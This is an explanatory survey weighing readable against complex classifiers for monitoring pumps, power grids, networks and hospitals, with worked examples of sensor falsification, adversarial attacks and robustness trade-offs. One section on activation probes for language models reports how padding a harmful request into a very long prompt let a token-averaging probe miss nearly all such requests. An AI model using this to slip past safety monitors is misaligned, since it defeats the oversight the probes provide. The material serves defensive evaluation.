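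Staff opinions are a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness and how much they looked at it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants who marked arousals in recordings gave an AI with explanations a trust rating of 8.8, compared with 7.3 for one without and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The paper treats this as a strong sign of misplaced trust. A systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found three studies on tabular data. All three linked explanations to higher perceived trust, and two warned that explanations could lead to too much or too little trust.

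Clinicians do have reasons for wanting explanations. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, some nurses and doctors said a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their own view, and a senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations most. The radiologists' results suggest that junior staff may also be the least able to tell when a plausible explanation is wrong.

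For power grids, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) asks how much AI support improves operators' learning, motivation and appropriate trust, and recommends introducing it in small steps so that trust can develop. Answering that question would take an experiment with grid operators. The studies described here that used readable models tested them on laypeople or AI specialists, and none gave trained operators a readable model with falsified inputs. A utility that relies on its staff to catch tampering would need to run that test itself, for instance by adding false readings to simulator training.

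### Reading one alarm for signs of tampering

An additive model lets the operator see exactly how much each sensor contributed to an alarm. The table shows the pump monitor's scores for a real bearing fault (vibration 1.5, temperature 1.0, pressure −0.8) and for four kinds of tampering. Every score includes the intercept of −3.

| Situation | Vibration | Temperature | Pressure | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
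| Real fault, true readings | +3.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Healthy pump, vibration falsely reported as 2.2 | +4.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Healthy pump, all three readings copied from a real fault | +3.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Real fault, vibration falsely reported as normal | 0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −1.6 | No |
| Real fault, every reading moved 0.5 toward normal | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.15 | −0.35 | No |

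The false alarm caused by vibration alone has the same score as the real one, but temperature contributes nothing to the score. An operator who knows that a failing bearing also runs hot would find this odd and check the vibration probe. The contributions show which probe to check first, which is the clearest benefit of readability in the example.

When the intruder copies all three readings from a real fault, the contributions are identical to that fault's. The operator can't find anything wrong on the display, because the monitor calculates every number on it from the readings. Only evidence from outside the model, such as a second probe or a visit to the pump, can reveal the deception.

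When an intruder silences an alarm by reporting normal vibration during a real fault, the combination of heat, low pressure and no vibration is suspicious, but the operator has no particular reason to look at it. A utility could display the contributions all the time, or whenever the score comes close to the threshold. The dense attack in the last row would then appear as a near miss, with a probability of 41%, but it would look like a milder version of the same fault, with no sign of tampering. A constant display would also show people more numbers, which made unusual cases harder to notice in the apartment experiments.

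Readability therefore helps mainly against sparse attacks, and mainly after an alarm has sounded. Even then, some of the benefit comes from the readings rather than the rule. An operator with an opaque monitor could also see high vibration next to a normal temperature if both appear on the screen. The weights also show that vibration was decisive, which matters more with 20 sensors than with three.

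An additive model also cannot detect the odd combination, because it scores vibration and temperature separately, just as the apartment model priced bathrooms without regard to bedrooms. The operator has to supply the knowledge of how the readings fit together, and the people who saw the apartment model's weights were worse at applying that kind of knowledge. An automatic check for unlikely combinations would be a better first safeguard, and the contributions could then help the operator investigate what it flags.

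### Explanations that mislead

In an additive model, the contributions and the intercept add up to the score, so the display matches the decision exactly. A post-hoc explanation is an approximation, and someone who controls the model can make it deceptive. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) shows that further training can drastically change a neural network's explanations while barely reducing its accuracy. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model is biased and, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model so that the explanations hide it. A regulator without the original model or the training data could not detect this.

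A supplier could similarly build an opaque monitor whose explanations point to sensible sensors while its output depends on an unreliable one. This requires control over the model, which an intruder on the sensor network usually lacks, but the intruder can still distort an explanation by changing the inputs. In an additive model, falsifying the vibration reading changes only the contribution of vibration. If an opaque model combines vibration with temperature, the same false reading can also change the share that SHAP attributes to temperature, and an operator might check a temperature sensor that is working properly.

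A display that describes the model exactly can still mislead the operator about the machine. If two probes on one bearing nearly always agree and the model uses only one of them, the display shows a strong contribution from that probe and zero from the other, even though both detected the fault equally well. An operator who thinks the zero means the second probe found nothing might overlook the best available check on the first.

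### When the advice and the attack are the same change

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have to differ for the model to give another answer, such as how much more income a rejected loan applicant would need. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, found that this advice got worse on several real datasets as robust training made the models more robust. The suggested data was further from the person's present data, and following the advice was less likely to produce the desired answer. Each person also had fewer valid options.

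The reason is easy to see in a linear model, where the flip distance is the smallest change that would produce another answer. For the pump alarm with a score of 1.4, the shortest advice is that the alarm would clear if vibration were 0.7 lower. An intruder who can falsify only one sensor would lower the vibration reading by the same 0.7. If an engineer increases that number to make the attack harder, the operator must also lower vibration by the larger amount to clear the alarm.

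The hypothetical monitors with weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) show how large the effect can be. The second monitor, with even weights, is four times as hard to fool with a sparse attack, but its operator gets four suggested changes instead of one, or a single change four times as large.

Krishna and colleagues' theorem for linear models limits how far the cost for an ordinary model can exceed the cost for a robust one, but it does not establish which is larger. Smaller weights alone have no effect on the flip distance. But robust training aims to move correctly classified cases further from the boundary, so advice about those cases should usually become more demanding. Misclassified cases could move closer to the boundary or further from it.

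How much this matters depends on who has to act on the advice. A loan applicant has to earn the extra income. A control-room operator uses the distance to judge how close the decision was, not as a target to meet. A larger distance helps the operator because a small sensor error can no longer explain the alarm. It may be more of a drawback for hospital staff, since a patient's readings would have to improve further before a robust monitor stopped raising the alert.

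A hospital can sometimes avoid the conflict, because the readings an intruder can falsify may not be the ones treatment is meant to change. If only the heart-rate monitor is exposed to the network, an engineer can cap the weight on heart rate to limit what an intruder gains by falsifying it. The same improvement in blood pressure can still clear the alert.

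## Comparisons in network security and other monitoring

An engineer choosing a monitor would ideally have accuracy, resistance to attack and the stability of explanations measured on the same monitoring data. Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey measured all three for network security in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026). One of their models seemed almost impossible to fool under one attack but failed badly under another, which matters for any comparison of readable and complex models.

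### Attacks on four network-security datasets

Rajhans and Khawarey used one dataset of web addresses, half of them from phishing sites, and three datasets of network traffic. On each dataset they trained a random forest and an XGBoost model of 100 or 200 trees, too many for anyone to read. They rescaled every feature to units of standard deviation and raised the attacker's ℓ∞ budget in equal steps from 0 to 0.30.

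Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy over that range of budgets:

RI = (area under the curve of accuracy against ε, from 0 to ε_max) / ε_max

Suppose accuracy is 0.98 without an attack, 0.50 at ε = 0.15 and 0.20 at ε = 0.30. If straight lines join these points, the index is 0.545. If the attack never reduced a model's accuracy, the index would equal the model's accuracy without an attack.

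The comparison included three attacks that query the model without access to its parameters. ZOO changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, estimates from the model's output how steeply the loss rises, and moves the features in the direction that seems most harmful. Square Attack tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that raise the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label and searches for the boundary where that label changes.

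| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusions) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
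| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

### How a weak attack makes a model look safe

On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under ZOO almost equals its clean accuracy, but under Square Attack it is only 0.36. The results differ because XGBoost's score changes in steps. Suppose the score jumps when a reading crosses 1.5, and the true reading is 1.7. Changing the reading by 0.001 has no effect on the score, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero, which gives it no direction for the attack. Lowering the reading by 0.25 would cross the threshold and stay within the budget. Square Attack tries changes of that size, so it can find the weakness.

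Running ZOO for longer had little effect on the phishing data. When Rajhans and Khawarey increased the number of steps from 20 to 200, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920. The random forest's fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.820, because averaging many trees makes the score smoother and gives ZOO some slope to use.

The choice of attack also changes which model looks better. XGBoost has the higher index on all four datasets under ZOO, but the random forest does on three of the four under Square Attack. Testing only with a weak attack can make a useful defence look harmful. When Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on phishing data that included examples altered by Square Attack, its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under that attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO, the weaker attack.

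An attack with poorly chosen settings can mislead in the same way. Rajhans and Khawarey also attacked a small neural network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, and found that it did less damage than a single full-sized step. They attribute this to the way PGD pulls each step back inside the budget. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. On UNSW-NB15, PGD did more damage than the single-step attack once the step size reached 0.05, which was large enough for ten steps to cover the whole budget.

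This matters for comparisons with readable models because an attack that follows slopes does the greatest possible damage to logistic regression but may do almost none to boosted trees. If a researcher used it on both, logistic regression would look much easier to fool even if the trees were weaker. The power-grid test had a milder form of this problem because its attack on boosted stumps was crude.

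*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, attacked logistic regression and a linear support vector machine directly, but attacked a random forest only with input changes computed against a separate logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, the forest's accuracy under attack was about 40.3%, while no model in the study exceeded 41.1% even without an attack. According to the preprint, the forest appeared robust largely because attacks computed against the linear model transferred poorly to it.

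The same preprint gives two different accuracies, 55.6% and 78.0%, for its support vector machine on MNIST under one PGD attack. Both are higher than the 54.3% it reports for a single-step attack of the same size. For a purely linear model, an engineer can skip both attacks and calculate how far an image must change before the prediction flips. The engineer subtracts each of the nine wrong digits' weights from the correct digit's and applies the flip-distance formula to each difference. The smallest of the nine results is the exact distance.

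A fair comparison would calculate robust accuracy exactly where possible, as with linear scores and boosted stumps. For tree ensembles too large for an exact solver, it should use the most damaging of several attacks. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a better attack could erase a small lead for the complex model.

### Explanations that change when the verdict does not

Rajhans and Khawarey also measured how far an attack moves a model's SHAP explanations. For each budget, they averaged the absolute change in SHAP value over all features and test records. Calling this average drift D(ε), their explanation-stability index is

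ESI = 1 − average over all budgets of D(ε) / D(ε_max)

The index is 0.5 if drift grows in proportion to the budget, and close to zero if the smallest changes already cause nearly all the drift.

| Data | ESI, random forest | ESI, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.287 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 |

These values come from inputs altered by ZOO, which rarely changed XGBoost's predictions on three of the four datasets. A security analyst could therefore receive a correct alert with an explanation that points to the wrong features. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's index is about as low as the test's ten budgets allow, assuming drift never falls as the budget grows. Changing each feature by a thirtieth of a standard deviation already moved the explanations about as far as the largest change did.

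Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that XGBoost's explanations are less stable because it adds up many small corrections, whereas a random forest averages its trees. They did not test this. Another possibility is that ZOO's nearly random changes push readings across many thresholds in both directions. The effects on the total score would then mostly cancel, but the contributions of individual features would still change.

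The index compares each model's drift only with its own maximum, which makes it unreliable for comparing models. Suppose one model's drift rises steadily to 0.30 at the largest budget, while a second model's drift jumps to 0.009 at a third of that budget and then rises slowly to 0.010. The first model scores 0.5 and the second about 0.22, although the first model's explanations moved thirty times as far.

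Something similar happened on HIKARI-2021. When Rajhans and Khawarey recalculated the index with Square Attack, XGBoost scored 0.176 and the random forest 0.093, which reversed the earlier order. They call this an artefact because XGBoost's drift was about ten times as large in absolute terms. But XGBoost's SHAP values are in log-odds and the forest's are in probabilities, so the absolute figures are not comparable either. It is therefore unclear from these data which model's explanations are more stable on that dataset.

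The study did not include a linear model, but an engineer can calculate how logistic regression would perform. If an attacker moves every reading by the full ε, each contribution to the score changes by ε times the absolute weight. Drift is then proportional to the budget, so logistic regression has an index of 0.5 under this attack, whatever its weights. At ε = 0.3, the pump monitor's contributions would change by 0.6 for vibration, 0.3 for temperature and 0.15 for pressure. A small falsification therefore changes the display only slightly, which helps an operator who reads it.

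Most of the published values are from single runs on a few hundred test records, but Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the two main comparisons with five random seeds. XGBoost's index was consistently much higher under ZOO than under Square Attack, with an average gap between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset. The random forest's lead in explanation stability was less certain, holding in all five runs on UNSW-NB15 but in only three on NF-ToN-IoT.

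The attacks also changed every feature independently, which can produce traffic records that no real connection could generate, such as one whose byte count does not fit its number of packets. The figures are therefore useful for comparing attacks but do not predict how often an intruder would succeed.

### Faster detectors with less to fall back on

Sparsity makes a readable model easier to control through a few inputs. *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2025) reports a related effect measured on real equipment. The data came from a laboratory fibre-optic network with six main nodes, which the experimenters attacked by injecting jamming signals and by squeezing a fibre to disturb the polarisation of its light. The detectors used 31 measurements that network operators already record, such as received power and error rates.

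Knapińska and Furdek trained a neural network, XGBoost and a support vector machine with curved boundaries. They used SHAP to find the most influential features and retrained each model on only 10 to 12 of them. Using fewer features did not reduce accuracy on untampered data when one detector had to recognise every type of attack. XGBoost's balanced accuracy, which gives attacks and normal records equal weight, went from 99.37% to 99.39%, and the support vector machine's from 91.4% to 92.9%. XGBoost also ran about twice as fast.

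They then replaced each model's most influential measurement with noise. The table shows the average loss of balanced accuracy.

| Model | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00% | 3.13% |
| XGBoost | 1.43% | 1.59% |
| Support vector machine | 8.70% | 12.54% |
| Average | 3.71% | 5.75% |

A detector with fewer features had fewer other measurements to rely on when one failed. For strong jamming within the signal's own frequency band, the average loss rose from 0.84% to 9.00%. This weakness did not show up in accuracy on clean data, so an engineer who removes features from a model should also test it with each sensor corrupted in turn.

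The number of features also overstates how much independent information the shortened detectors had. The 11 features the neural network kept came from only six measured quantities, since the average, minimum and maximum of one quantity count as three features. Ranking features by importance does not prevent this overlap, because related statistics often rank highly together.

The experiment has limited bearing on interpretable models, because none of the three models was linear and a neural network with 11 inputs is still opaque. The noise was also random, so a deliberate intruder could reduce performance much more. Feature selection barely reduced XGBoost's performance, which suggests that the effect of using fewer features depends on the model and on which features remain.

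### An early smart-grid benchmark and a test on music

Researchers had already proposed measuring explanations and robustness together for power grids. In *Benchmark Evaluation of Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sen, Glomb and colleagues (2023) built software for comparing intrusion detectors on six public datasets. The software measures the smallest ℓ2 change that alters a detector's output and the largest change in an explanation when the inputs move by up to 0.01.

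Sen and colleagues' case study reported only explanation results. It compared two ways of explaining an ensemble of logistic regression, a decision tree and a small neural network. One treated the ensemble as a single opaque model, and the other combined each feature's importance in the three members. The second method was slower but gave more stable explanations on some datasets. The study established a way to measure robustness alongside explanations but provides no evidence on whether readable detectors are easier to fool.

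An experiment on music recognition addressed that question more directly, although the task is not safety-related. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, trained neural networks to rate the emotions in film music. Their interpretable network estimates seven qualities that a listener can recognise, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and combines them with a linear formula. A person can see how the seven qualities produce a rating, but not how the network derives them from the sound.

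Hoedt and colleagues attacked an interpretable network that rates music, two opaque networks, and adversarially trained versions of the opaque ones. The attack increased the interpretable network's error far less than that of the ordinary opaque networks, and about as much as that of the adversarially trained ones. On unaltered music, the interpretable network's ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, against 0.73 and 0.70 for the ordinary opaque networks. The adversarially trained networks scored 0.67 and 0.66, so both approaches to robustness lowered the correlation with human ratings by a similar amount.

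One of the opaque networks had the same architecture as the interpretable one, so the architecture alone probably does not explain the result. But the interpretable network was also trained on 5,000 clips labelled with the seven qualities, whereas the opaque networks were trained only on the 360 film-music clips. Robust accuracy can require much more data than clean accuracy, so the additional clips may have helped as much as the readable qualities did. A fairer test would train the opaque network on the same additional clips, with labels that have no meaning to a listener.

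The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the significance test seems to treat 36 test clips, each scored in ten training runs, as 360 independent cases. The result is a reason to try meaningful intermediate features in a monitor, but it provides little evidence about logistic regression on sensor readings.

### Logistic regression on a language model's activations

Companies that run large language models also need monitors, for example to detect users who ask for help with a cyberattack. One such monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier whose inputs are numbers the language model computes while it processes a conversation. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on the activations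 from one layer.

A linear probe uses the same formula as the pump monitor, but its inputs have no names or physical units. An operator learns nothing about the conversation from knowing that activation 2,107 has a weight of 0.03. The probe is therefore not an interpretable classifier, even though its score is a weighted sum. If it averages its scores over all the tokens, a screen can still show exactly how much each token contributed. The operator can then see where to look in a long conversation, but not what the probe detected there, because each token's activations also depend on the text before it.

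Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since they use activations the language model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models trained or instructed to do the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

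With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, a far larger share than most services would have. If only 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them and 999 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and checking the uncertain cases with a model that needs more compute. They also found that the probe improved when they added as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

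Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind research that informed the probes now running in the company's public Gemini models. They trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on new kinds of prompts, including very long ones padded with code. The linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.7% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones.

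Averaging explains most of this failure. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, in a prompt of 100,000 tokens whose other tokens each score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the probe raises no alarm. Using the highest average over any short stretch of text avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

| Monitor | Harmful requests missed, short prompts | Harmful requests missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
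|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Nonlinear probe chosen by the team | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The chosen probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, calculates weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest one. Unlike the linear probe, it does not use a linear formula, but it makes far fewer errors on long prompts. It is only slightly harder to interpret, because nobody could interpret the linear probe's inputs either. Kramár and colleagues reduced errors further by sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the uncertainty in their estimates is wide.

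Simple averaging worked much better for McKenzie and colleagues, whose averaging probe performed almost as well as their best design. Signs that a conversation is high-stakes tend to run through the whole text, whereas a harmful request can occupy a few lines of a huge prompt. Engineers should therefore choose how to combine token scores based on how the evidence is likely to be spread through the text, and test the probe on inputs of the lengths expected in use.

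A probe may also stop working when the company updates the language model it monitors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four language models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained to follow instructions, and the other was trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model. The direction in activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

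If nothing else changed, the old weights would still capture 82% of the separation between the classes after a turn of 35°, because the cosine of 35° is 0.82. In the successors trained on reasoning text, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. But a steady AUC does not guarantee that the old alarm threshold still works. If every score shifted by the same amount, the number of alarms could change while AUC stayed the same, so an engineer should recheck the threshold after each update.

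Tsatsos also compared the probes with logistic regressions that used only counts of words or short sequences of letters in the prompt. This comes close to directly testing how much a classifier gains from inputs people can't read, since both kinds of classifier use the same formula and a person can at least see which words raised the text classifier's score. The main test set is hard for classifiers that count words because alarming words appear in both classes, as in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On that set, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

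On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the language model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful, so they were partly responding to alarming language. Tsatsos cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts matched probes at detecting malicious requests, and both failed on new kinds of data. A company that wants its reviewers to see why a prompt raised an alarm should try a word-based classifier on its own traffic before accepting one whose inputs nobody can read.

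## How to weigh readability, accuracy and robustness

No kind of model has been the hardest to fool in every test, so a utility has to compare models on its own records and against the attacker it expects. It also needs a rule for choosing between models when the most readable one is not the most robust.

### Drawing up a shortlist

An engineer can make the choice in six steps:

1. List the sensors an attacker could reach and the largest false change each could report without tripping an existing check. Treat sensors that share a gateway or a password as one.
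2. Measure how many ordinary events each model misses and how often it raises a false alarm, using records from after the training period.
3. Calculate how many events each model misses under the worst change that the listed sensors allow.
4. Run each model in a simulator with trained operators and record the share of its misses that they catch.
5. Discard any model that another one beats on accuracy, robustness and readability.
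6. Compare the remaining models by the harm to expect from their mistakes.

If the limits apply directly to the model's features, the engineer can compute the worst change exactly for a linear score, boosted stumps or a small tree. For most other models, the engineer has to work with bounds. Suppose boosted stumps have an exact robust accuracy of 70% and attacks reduce a neural network's accuracy to 65%. The stumps are more robust, because a better attack could only lower the network's figure. If attacks reduce the network's accuracy only to 80%, the engineer can't conclude that the network is more robust until certification also puts its robust accuracy above 70%.

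Counting weights or conditions is an easier way to measure readability than running a simulator trial, but the count may not predict what operators will do. In the experiments on operators' error detection, people who could see a short rule were often no better at catching its mistakes than people who could not.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A utility has three candidates with the same rate of false alarms.

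| Monitor | Ordinary events missed | Attacked events missed | Share of misses that operators catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short logistic regression | 4% | 60% | 30% |
| B: hardened tree ensemble | 6% | 20% | 10% |
| C: undefended neural network | 5% | 70% | 8% |

A beats C on all three counts, so the engineer discards C. The choice between A and B depends on q, the share of real events during which an attacker tampers with the readings. Leaving the operators out for now, the overall miss rates are

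A: 0.04 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q

B: 0.06 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q

A and B miss the same share of events when q, the share of events that are attacked, is 0.02 / 0.42, or 4.8%. B misses fewer events than A only when q is higher than that. In a year with 200 ordinary events, B misses four more of them than A does. B is 40 percentage points less likely than A to miss an attacked event, so it takes ten attacked events to make up for those four misses.

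Operators can change which monitor is the better choice. If they catch 30% of A's misses, its miss rates fall to 2.8% and 42%. If they also catch 10% of B's, its miss rates fall to 5.4% and 18%, and the break-even share becomes 9.8%. At a share of 7%, A, the readable monitor, is the better choice only with the operators' help.

That result depends on the operators catching attacked events as reliably as ordinary ones. They may catch fewer, because a falsified reading can make the display look normal. If they catch 30% of A's ordinary misses but only 10% of its attacked ones, the break-even share drops to 6.7%. If they catch the same proportion of both monitors' misses, the share returns to 4.8%, and readability has no effect on the choice.

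The example also counts every miss as equally harmful. An intruder who hides an event probably means to cause damage, and the event may do more harm than an ordinary fault. If a missed attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary miss, the break-even share falls from 4.8% to 0.5% without the operators' help, and from 9.8% to 1.1% with it.

Before choosing between A and B, the engineer should check whether there is a better candidate. Robustly trained boosted stumps can be both readable and hardened. Suppose such a model, monitor D, misses 5% of ordinary events and 30% of attacked ones, and operators catch a quarter of its misses. If all misses are equally harmful, and operators' catches are counted, A is best when less than 4.6% of events are attacked, D is best from there to 27%, and B is best above that. D is less accurate than A on ordinary events and less robust than B, but it is the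 best choice over most of the range a utility is likely to consider.

### When the attacker chooses the moment

The break-even share assumes that attacks fall on events at random. An intruder who knows the model can instead watch the readings and strike only when the permitted change is large enough to hide the event. Such an opportunity arises in 60% of events with monitor A and 20% with monitor B. If the events are independent, an intruder who watches three of them has a 94% chance of finding at least one opportunity against A and a 49% chance against B. Over ten events, the chances rise to almost 100% and 89%, so the hardened monitor delays a patient intruder but probably doesn't stop one.

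An attacker who waits for a fault before calculating an attack has more time in some systems than in others. A bearing can deteriorate for weeks, whereas a grid disturbance is over in seconds. But an attacker who can cause the disturbance, for instance by disconnecting a generator, can choose one that the monitor is likely to miss.

The choice of monitor can also affect how often attackers tamper with events, so a low attack rate under a robust monitor is poor evidence that a weaker one would be safe. Suppose a utility installs B and finds that attackers tamper with 2% of events. At that share, B misses 6.3% of all events and A would miss 5.1%. But if A's weakness attracted more attempts and raised the share to 8%, A would miss 8.5%.

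When nobody can estimate the share, an engineer can examine the most dangerous events one at a time, such as the losses of a grid's ten largest generators, and check whether each model's alarm is certified for each event within the attacker's limits. A model that misses more minor faults but has a certified alarm for all ten losses may be preferable to one with a better average, because an attacker who can choose the event will choose a dangerous one.

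### When false alarms are costly

Suppose instead that A raises 20 false alarms a year and B raises 60, and that 20 false alarms do as much harm as one missed event. B's 40 extra false alarms then do as much harm as two misses. Without any catches by operators, B now has to make up for six misses a year instead of four, so the break-even share of attacked events rises from 4.8% to 7.0%, or 15 attacked events for every 200 ordinary ones. The engineer could raise B's alarm threshold until its false alarms matched A's, but B would then miss more events and need testing again.

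An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately, and has far more quiet moments to choose from than real events. Lowering the pump monitor's threshold from 50% to 20% makes alarms harder to silence, but it also makes false alarms easier to trigger. When all readings are at their usual values, the shift needed in every reading falls from 0.86 to 0.46. A monitor that an intruder can set off at will may be as useless as one that stays silent, so the engineer should calculate robust accuracy separately for events and for quiet periods.

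### The case against robust models

Hardening the classifier is only one way to reduce the harm from attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations should first make attacks rarer and harder by other means. They support this with a break-even calculation like the one above. If an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and attackers tamper with a share p of all cases, the robust model breaks even when

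z = p × A

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using instead.

The formula favours the robust model by assuming that every attack defeats the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is without one. For monitors A and B, with accuracies of 96% and 94%, it gives a break-even share of 2.1%, less than half the 4.8% that follows from their miss rates under attack. But the formula also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Raff and colleagues accept that a successful attack can do orders of magnitude more harm than an ordinary error, and that this can justify a robust model.

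Training adds a further cost. If hardening costs an extra D for each case the model will handle, it pays only when an error costs more than

D / (p × A − z)

and it never pays if z is larger than p × A. With A = 96%, p = 5% and z = 2%, the denominator is 0.028. A hardening bill of $28,000 spread over 1,000 events is $28 per event, so an error would have to cost more than $1,000. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. That is a serious objection for a large neural network but a weak one for logistic regression, which is cheap to train robustly.

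Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and concluded that ordinary security measures would have been enough in most of them. Criminals in China, for example, used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys instead of building a more robust face recogniser. The antivirus product Cylance was an exception. Researchers evaded it by copying text from its list of trusted files into malicious ones. The product runs on customers' computers, where anyone can study it, and Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies.

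An organisation can counter evasion by restricting who may submit inputs, adding hand-written rules, or retraining the model often enough that a prepared attack goes out of date. It can also have experts check a random sample of decisions to estimate the largest share that could have been attacked. For example, if a utility's experts check 62 randomly chosen events and find no tampering, the utility can be 95% confident that less than 4.8% of events were tampered with. This works only if the experts would have recognised tampering, and it applies only to past events and doesn't predict what an intruder will do next.

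The argument is weaker for a control room than for an ordinary business. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend considering robust models for governments and their suppliers, for targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for companies whose models are built into other people's software. An electricity grid plausibly offers a hostile state a high reward. Raff and colleagues also dismiss most white-box attacks as impractical, because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a short linear model, which an attacker can work out with much less access.

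They also have limited evidence of how often attacks happen. They rated the risk of each type of attack by their own judgement, and unnoticed evasions leave no cases to review. They expect attacks on models to become relatively more attractive as other defences improve, so a utility that accepts their argument today should repeat the calculation regularly.

### Checks outside the classifier

A physical plausibility check compares readings that ought to agree. In the pump example with a score of 1.4, vibration is 1.5 and temperature is 1.0. An intruder who controls only the vibration sensor can silence the alarm by lowering its reading by 0.7. Suppose a check flags any hot bearing whose vibration is below its temperature, both measured in standard deviations. The intruder can then lower vibration by only 0.5 without being flagged, and the alarm still sounds because the score is 0.4. To silence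 it without being flagged, the intruder needs to control both sensors, and can then lower each reading by 0.47, which keeps the difference between them. The check will also flag some genuine faults that behave unusually, so the utility must count those as false alarms.

Redundant sensors also force the intruder to take over more equipment. Suppose three vibration probes on the bearing read 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and the monitor uses the middle value. If an intruder makes the second probe report zero, the middle value falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and the score falls only from 1.4 to 1.2. No false value from that one probe can lower the score further. Averaging the three readings would give much less protection, because a false reading below −0.6 would silence the alarm. The protection fails if the intruder controls a gateway that two of the probes share.

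A runtime monitor of robustness checks the classifier's answers as it gives them. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built one called Clemont. It stores each input x with the classifier's answer z. After every new decision, it searches for a past input x′ with answer z′ such that

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and distance(z, z′) > δ

In a control room, Clemont would show staff nearly identical sets of readings that received different labels. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it can check an opaque model that is too large to certify.

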